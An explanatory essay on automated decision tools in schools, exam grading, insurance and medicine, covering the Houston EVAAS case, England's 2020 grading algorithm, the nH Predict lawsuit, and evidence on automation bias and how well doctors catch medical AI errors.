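The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with a system it could not verify. It paid the software company SAS to calculate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. The program, EVAAS, was a statistical model and, unlike today's AI systems, did not use machine learning. It compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with average progress across Texas, divided the difference by its standard error and sorted teachers into five bands, from well above average to well below. By 2012 the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective on these scores.

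A teacher who doubted a score had almost no information with which to challenge it. SAS treated the formula and code as trade secrets, and the district did not have them either. The district conceded that data-entry mistakes or faults in the code could make scores wrong. But correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could have changed other teachers' scores. The teachers' expert, who had limited access to the material, could not reproduce the results.

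The scores may also have influenced the supervisors who were supposed to judge teaching independently. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Clarin Collins interviewed four teachers whom Houston had decided not to re-employ, and reported in 2012 that supervisors had adjusted classroom ratings to agree with EVAAS. The sample was small and the teachers were probably unhappy with the district, but a supervisor whose ratings keep contradicting the official scores has an obvious reason to change them.

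The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. He reasoned that the Constitution lets a government employer rely on a blunt measure. But he allowed a trial on their claim that the district was denying teachers due process by putting their jobs at risk over scores they had no meaningful way to check. If the teachers won, he added, the remedy would be to drop the policy, and the company could keep its secrets.

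The case was settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while they remained unverifiable, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. It had already stopped using EVAAS. The teachers thus won a chance to check the calculations, but Cincinnati's teachers had much more, because a colleague who had watched their lessons discussed the ratings with them.

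### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed England's schools in March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. It asked the exams regulator, Ofqual, to arrange replacement grades and keep national results close to those of earlier years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest.

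For most A-levels, the exams that decide university places, Ofqual's model used the teachers' ranking of pupils but not the teachers' grades. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil was unlikely to get one. Past results are a poor guide for small groups, so the model gave the teachers' grades more weight for those groups and used only those grades for the smallest. That favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes.

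On 13 August pupils learned that about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Pupils could not appeal against their teacher's ranking, but a school could appeal if Ofqual or an exam board had used the wrong data, or if the school's past results were a misleading guide to that year's pupils. Outside experts also had trouble examining the model in advance. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two statisticians to help, but it refused the confidentiality agreement they would have had to sign, which restricted what they could say about the model for years.

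Ofqual had a reason to distrust the teachers' grades, which would have given A or A* to about 38% of entries, up from about 25% the year before. Schools had also had no chance to compare their standards with one another. Teachers who know their pupils can rank them fairly well, but they have less idea how a grade B in their own school compares with one 200 miles away. The model therefore left the ranking to teachers. But it also tied each pupil's result to the performance of strangers who had sat the exam in earlier years, which was much harder to defend to the pupil.

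Protests ended the use of the model before the appeals process had much effect. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's chief executive resigned the following week. In 2021, with exams cancelled again, teachers set the grades, subject to checks by schools and exam boards, and nearly 45% of A-level entries across the United Kingdom received an A or A*. Teachers had regained their discretion, but the problem of comparing schools remained unsolved.

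### nH Predict

Everyone agreed that software had produced the scores and grades in Houston and England, but in a Minnesota lawsuit the insurer UnitedHealth disputes that its software decided anything. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

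His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut off such care. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital.

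UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the workflow. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, can approve care but cannot deny it. Only about 122 doctors, called medical directors, can deny it, and they do so case by case under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use nH Predict's estimates to plan a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home, and to help set the date of the next review, when they either approve a longer stay or send the case to a medical director.

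Even if UnitedHealth is right, the software can influence when somebody asks whether a patient's cover should end. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgement, but their freedom to do so may depend on how managers evaluate them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, a coordinator could disagree with nH Predict about one patient but would risk discipline by doing so often.

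Patients could appeal denials, and those who did usually won. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests to enter a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Across 19 insurers, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. They won 97% of appeals against denials by naviHealth. At the overall rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 180 appeals and 171 reversals, while the 820 patients who did not appeal would go without the care or find another way to pay for it.

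These figures do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because they concern admission to a facility, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for those decisions in May 2023. The "90% error rate" that the plaintiffs attribute to nH Predict also comes from appealed denials, which were probably weaker than the rest. But the 97% figure is still awkward for UnitedHealth's defence, because if doctors made those denials one by one without the software, their review gave little protection to the patients who appealed.

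Most of the plaintiffs' claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that they paid premiums for this kind of review and got another. They could win on that point without proof that any prediction was wrong.

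In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board had done about the program (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company may withhold the data, rules and source code. The order cites a staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the patients' case, but UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor along with the software, so the figures don't show how much, if anything, each contributed to the increase.

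By late 2026 no court had decided whether nH Predict had replaced the doctors' judgement. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the patients until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. In September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence, extended one of the patients' deadlines and invited proposals to move others, so the trial may come even later.

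### Tools that professionals control themselves

Accountants and lawyers in English firms had much more say over their software. *Accommodating Machine Learning Algorithms in Professional Service Firms* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2024) draws on 80 interviews and more than 800 media documents, all collected between 2018 and 2020. Accountants were using machine learning to pick out risks in a company's records, and lawyers were using it to review and produce documents. Many of these professionals co-operated, although earlier research had suggested they would resist software that took over part of their judgement and whose results could not be explained. Faulconbridge and colleagues attribute their co-operation to the control they had over how the algorithms were introduced into their work and how the firm reorganised the work around them.

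In these firms the senior professionals are also the owners, so they can approve or block a new system, and they expect to be consulted. Few hospital doctors or teachers have comparable power. According to Faulconbridge and colleagues, firms could govern themselves collegially partly because they needed little outside capital. Hospitals need buildings and scanners, and whoever pays for those will want a say in the software too. A hospital can still copy part of the arrangement by giving a department's doctors a formal vote on which system to buy and the right to change its threshold or switch it off.

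Whether automation strengthens the hierarchy or the professionals depends largely on who controls the tool's settings, its testing and the time it saves. Managers and vendors gain control when they choose the target and the threshold, when they cut reviewers' time before the promised savings arrive, and when professionals must justify disagreeing with the tool but not agreeing with it. Professionals gain control when they can test the tool on their own cases and act on what they find, and when the hours it saves go to difficult patients or struggling pupils.

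However, professionals may disagree about which work to defend. *Same Threat, Different Futures*, a study presented in August 2026, draws on interviews with 72 physicians about which tasks they hoped to give AI and which they hoped to keep. Some wanted to keep doing the analysis themselves with AI's help, while others would let AI do it and check the results. A third group would hand over the analysis to have more time with patients, and a fourth would supervise AI that worked autonomously, so that care could reach more people. Women were more likely to want to do the work themselves, and men to oversee it. Doctors trained in the United States cared more about controlling the analysis than those trained abroad did.

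These are hopes, and doctors may change their minds after using the systems for a year. But the higher-status groups tended to prefer oversight, and they are the most likely to sit on the committee that chooses the software. They could set the thresholds and review the logs while less senior colleagues worked through the queue. Doctors would then control the system, but most of them would have less discretion than before.

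## Can doctors tell when an AI system is wrong?

Doctors who would rather supervise AI than do the analysis themselves assume they will notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors software that is sometimes wrong, often by design, and counting the errors they catch. Doctors catch some, and experienced doctors usually catch more. But many doctors also follow wrong advice on cases they could have got right alone, or reject correct advice.

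### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the mistakes it causes into commission errors and omission errors. A doctor makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

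A doctor makes an omission error by missing something because the software did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the software had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, they also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, omission errors are probably harder to guard against than commission errors, because a wrong suggestion gives the reader something to check.

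Doctors tend to check an AI system less carefully as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a radiologist checks 100 scans a day. If the software is right on 80% of them, the radiologist sees 20 errors a day and soon learns what they look like. At 98% there are two errors a day, and at 99.8% there is one every five days. Each check takes as long as before but is much less likely to find an error, and hundreds of correct outputs in a row are a good reason to expect another. Relying on the software is then reasonable, but the radiologist can't know in advance which scans it will get wrong.

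Doctors also defer to one another. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert.

### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Whether review improves on the AI's own results depends on three numbers. Take a task with two possible answers, such as "normal" and "abnormal". Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *s* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer keeps, and *d* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. With only two answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one. The accuracy of the doctor and the system together is therefore

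T = a·s + (1 − a)·d

The first term counts the correct outputs that survive the review, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer puts right. Review beats the AI alone when T is greater than *a*, which rearranges to

(1 − a)·d > a·(1 − s)

In other words, the reviewer has to correct more errors than he or she introduces. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases for a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors.

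| AI accuracy | AI errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct AI outputs | Wrongful overrides that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 900 | 60 (6.7%) |
| 98% | 20 | 12 | 980 | 12 (1.2%) |

A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs would comfortably improve on the system that is 80% accurate. But with the system that is 98% accurate, the same reviewer would replace 49 correct answers with wrong ones in every 1,000 outputs. Because that system makes only 20 errors, the reviewer would add more errors than they removed even if they caught all 20.

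The formula counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, so a review that slightly lowers accuracy could still be worthwhile if it prevents the worst errors. The values of *s* and *d* also depend on how much a doctor defers to the software. If doctors ignored it, and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, both numbers would equal the doctors' own accuracy. Once they start to defer, *s* rises and *d* falls, because they accept more of the software's outputs, whether correct or wrong.

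### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in November, 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of recommendations from an AI system that got steadily worse. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors, who work under supervision, and 11 were more experienced.

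The researchers told the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that, and none for the last ten. Half the participants saw each recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half used a procedure called cognitive forcing, in which they listened and recorded their own classification before seeing the AI's, and could then change their answer.

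With the system's help, participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, but only 58% of the last ten. The recordings had not become harder, since the answers that the cognitive-forcing group gave before seeing the system's advice did not get significantly worse. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

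Participants in the cognitive-forcing group became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were about as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made participants question their own judgement rather than the system's when the two disagreed.

The formula helps explain the result in the first block, where *a* was 0.9 and T was about 0.81. We can't calculate *s* and *d* separately from an average score, but it limits their possible values. If participants caught every error the AI made, they must have overridden about 21% of its correct outputs, and if they caught none, about 9%. To match the AI's accuracy, they could have overridden at most 11% of its correct outputs in the first case and none in the second. So participants overrode too many correct outputs to match the AI, however good they were at catching errors.

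In the last block every output was wrong. Because *a* was zero, T equals *d*, and participants overrode 58% of the errors. Deciding by coin toss would have overridden about half. But in this block the researchers also paired each heart sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. Some participants may have taken it that way, while the wrong trace may have misled others, so Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the false recommendations.

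Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who had recorded their own answer first scored 52%, against 65% for the others. This is weak evidence of harm, given the mismatched traces and only 24 people in each group, but Schlicker and colleagues had predicted a benefit.

Unlike doctors in a clinic, participants couldn't examine the patient, look at other test results or order an ultrasound of the heart. But they had no other patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked. The system's decline was also unusually steep, and a real fault might be subtler or come and go. If accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, for example, the system would make about one extra error in every 17 cases, and a doctor who used it a few times a week might take months to notice.

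### Better than the AI, or no worse than the doctor?

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The doctor and the AI together should either outperform the AI alone or do at least as well as the doctor would unaided. Participants failed to outperform the AI in the first block. They did outperform it in the later blocks, when it was easier to beat, but they were less accurate than unaided participants.

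The first standard, beating the system, tests whether the doctor adds anything to it, which matters to anyone who wants to remove the reviewer. The second, matching the unaided doctor, matters to a hospital deciding whether to introduce the software, because its patients now depend on unaided doctors. The first is harder to meet when the system is more accurate than the doctors, and the second is harder when it is less accurate. A malfunction can reverse this overnight, making it wrong for doctors to keep deferring to a system they were previously right to trust.

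### Does experience protect doctors?

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice in a 2023 experiment, but even the experts followed a lot of it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

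Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced readers, and 82% and 46% for very experienced readers.

BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a reader can reject a wrong rating and choose another wrong one. The formula still works if *d* counts only the errors that readers replaced with the correct rating. Of the last 40 suggestions, 28 were right, so *a* was 0.7. The combined accuracy is then about 62% for inexperienced readers, 64% for moderately experienced ones and 71% for very experienced ones. Only the very experienced readers would have been more accurate than the invented system, by about one percentage point. But a system in clinical use would make far fewer errors, and no patient's treatment depended on these answers.

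Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers checked brain scans for bulges in the arteries. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. With so few readers, one or two experts who were unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have accounted for much of the difference.

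Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 small images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But at a rate of about 7%, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11%. A time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

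To measure how much advice influences someone, psychologists divide the change in the person's estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while family doctors who assessed cancer risk with AI gave its advice a weight of 0.54.

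In a related statistical analysis, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much influence as their own, and more when they were short of time. Averaging one's estimate with that of an independent adviser of similar ability is sensible, so this weight alone does not show that they trusted the AI too much. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance was higher among those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor sign of careful checking.

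### When a chatbot is wrong

A radiologist can check an AI system's mark on a scan by looking at that part of the image. When a chatbot offers a diagnosis in fluent prose, a doctor may have to repeat much of the reasoning to check it. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation directly.

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained in AI would catch a chatbot's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual medical references. For half the doctors, the researchers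 had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups saw sound advice in three of the six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the other three, they lowered them there by an average of about 28 points.

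As Sánchez points out, every participant in the trial had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show whether training reduces automation bias. It shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable, but untrained ones might have done just as badly or much worse. Some readers have concluded more than this. The emergency doctor Sam Ashoo (2026), for example, writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that training made no difference to automation bias.

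Ashoo also describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians tried to spot false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors would probably catch more.

According to Ashoo, a doctor verifying a chatbot's answer must check that the sources exist and contain what the chatbot attributes to them, that it has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the evidence and suits the patient. Following a link is quick, but checking the conclusion can mean reading the studies and working out the answer independently, in which case the chatbot has saved little work. A doctor short of time will be tempted to check the sources and accept the interpretation and conclusion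 unchecked.

### Do explanations help?

Dratsch suggested several remedies in 2023, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Systems could show how probable each output is, users could learn how the system produces its outputs, and hospitals could make sure users feel accountable for their decisions.

In several studies, explanations of an AI system's advice did not help reviewers detect its errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading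 explanations made diagnoses worse and correct ones brought no significant improvement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that nearly all types of explanation can change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

Doctors can find it hard to tell when an AI system is wrong partly because the explanation it generates may also be wrong. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, contrasts such explanations with a simple clinical score, whose workings a doctor can inspect directly. A chatbot's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but it can still be useful if it points the doctor to evidence he or she can check, such as a shadow on the scan or an abnormal blood test.

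There is also evidence that explanations help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of advice from GPT-4 in an experiment with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases. Some participants saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, some a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and others one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without AI. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

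Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. This seems right compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not compared with the bare diagnosis. When the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80% of cases with the list, about 30% with the reasoning, and 25 to 31% with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning prompt also made GPT-4 more accurate, at 80% against 75%. The reasoning's overall advantage over the bare diagnosis remained when they adjusted for the AI's correctness, but it was no longer clear when they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

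After rejecting a diagnosis, the radiologists also had to write their own. Those who saw the AI's reasoning kept at least 91% of its correct diagnoses and rejected about 70% of its wrong ones. If they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the right one, their accuracy would have been about 87%. But every group was less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. By the formula, the radiologists who saw the reasoning corrected at most about 37% of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

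Whether an explanation helps may depend on what the reader already knows. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied how the public and primary care doctors diagnose skin conditions with AI. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced doctors were not swayed when the AI was wrong, while medical students were more deferential. Experts could check the explanation against what they knew, but beginners treated it as part of the evidence.

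### Showing uncertainty

A useful uncertainty display would show reviewers which cases to check. Suppose a system is right on 980 of 1,000 cases and marks 50 as uncertain, including 15 of its 20 errors. It is right on only 70% of those 50. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors among them could wrongly override about a quarter of the correct outputs before doing net harm. With the same catch rate in the other 950 cases, the reviewer could wrongly override only 0.3% of the correct outputs. So the reviewer should examine the 50 closely and seldom override the rest. The disadvantage is that the five unmarked errors now look reliable and will probably get less attention than before.

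*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this kind with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

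The result is promising for something a hospital could add cheaply, but the trial can't show whether the benchmark score or the light made the difference. The researchers also planted the errors, and other language models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all the models make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light will be green. Greengrass warns more generally that a confidence display may only reassure doctors if it ignores missing data or weaknesses in the evidence.

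### Deciding before looking

The evidence is mixed on cognitive forcing, which here means having people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit in their heart-sound experiment. In the skin experiments, Xu and colleagues found that both doctors and lay people did worse with a wrong AI suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgement. The heart-sound participants rated their listening skills as middling on average, and many were students. Writing down an answer first may help only people who trust that answer enough to stick to it. The skin study was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Most of the evidence from both studies concerns single decisions made on a screen.

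Early advice also helps when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Showing the AI's answer first may therefore raise *s* and lower *d*, while hiding it does the reverse. That would make cognitive forcing most useful where the system is often wrong and the doctors are good at the task unaided. Cognitive forcing might also help doctors keep their skills, but it takes time, so a hospital that bought software to let its radiologists read twice as many scans is unlikely to let them read every scan unaided first.

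## Does a doctor's review make AI care better or worse?

Suppose doctors alone correctly diagnose 75 of 100 patients, an AI system alone 90, and doctors who review the system's output 82. With the system, the doctors correctly diagnose seven more patients than they would alone, but eight fewer than the system would alone. The hospital can truthfully report that the software improved its doctors' diagnoses, even though the doctors' review made the software's diagnoses less accurate.

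People who argue about review often confuse three comparisons. Two match the standards Schlicker and colleagues proposed for oversight: doctors with the software against doctors without it, and against the software alone. The third, the software alone against doctors alone, shows which is better unaided but not how well they would do together, because that depends on which outputs the doctors change. Few trials make all three.

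### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence that doctors do better with AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI software. The software determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images, and helped them look for tumours. According to Sánchez, radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less reading.

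The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before a woman's next screening or within two years of her last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial only had to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The software did not cause more false alarms either, since 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear in both groups.

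With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates amount to roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at the next round, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. But some tumours may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them would have done more harm than good. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

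MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. The software partly replaced the second human reader, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Because no group relied on the software alone, the trial can't show whether a radiologist's review made the results better or worse than the software's would have been alone.

Colonoscopy trials also lack a group with AI alone, for the practical reason that a doctor still has to steer the instrument and remove any growths. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software that points out growths during the examination raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

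### Six cases and GPT-4

AI helped doctors much less in the best-known trial of open-ended diagnosis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which ran at the end of 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they named possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%.

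The doctors questioned GPT-4 themselves instead of reviewing the answers that had scored 92%. They may have received worse answers, because the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds. These numbers therefore don't prove that doctors make AI less accurate, though many people have cited them as proof. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might do better if they were trained in prompting or if hospitals built good prompts into the software. They also warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case. The 92% came from only three runs through six cases, and GPT-4 is now obsolete.

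In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the same research group tested GPT-4 on decisions about what to do next for a patient. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists the results of both trials and of a 2025 study in which 20 doctors used a Google model to work on difficult published cases.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
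| Diagnosing six cases (reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing five cases (reasoning score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosing 302 published cases (right answer among the first ten) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In all three studies, doctors with AI scored higher than doctors alone but lower than AI alone. They were 16 points behind the AI in the first study but less than one point behind in the second, where using the AI closed almost the whole gap between doctors and the AI. How much a doctor's involvement lowers the AI's score therefore varies, even with the same model and similar doctors.

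### Birds and hotel reviews

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

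The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. But when the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

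In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI in advance. These combinations did slightly better than the better of the two working alone, but with so few experiments the gain could be due to chance. The pooled results are therefore good evidence about people who review every AI decision, but weak evidence about other ways of sharing the work.

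Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, reports that human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants found out whether their answers had been right. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results without it. The reanalysis compares different experiments, so other differences between them could explain these patterns. Doctors vary in how much feedback they get: a radiologist may see the biopsy result within days, while an emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient sent home.

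### Trials with real patients

Some systems have treated or screened patients without a doctor approving each decision. Sánchez describes a trial in which one such system checked eye photographs of 900 people with diabetes for damage caused by the disease. It detected the damage in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Because the trial tested the system against these fixed targets, it showed that the system was good enough to use but not that it was better than a specialist.

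*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. Part of the advantage may have come from availability, since an AI can adjust a dose every day, while a patient may wait weeks for an appointment. That availability benefits patients, but it isn't evidence of better judgement.

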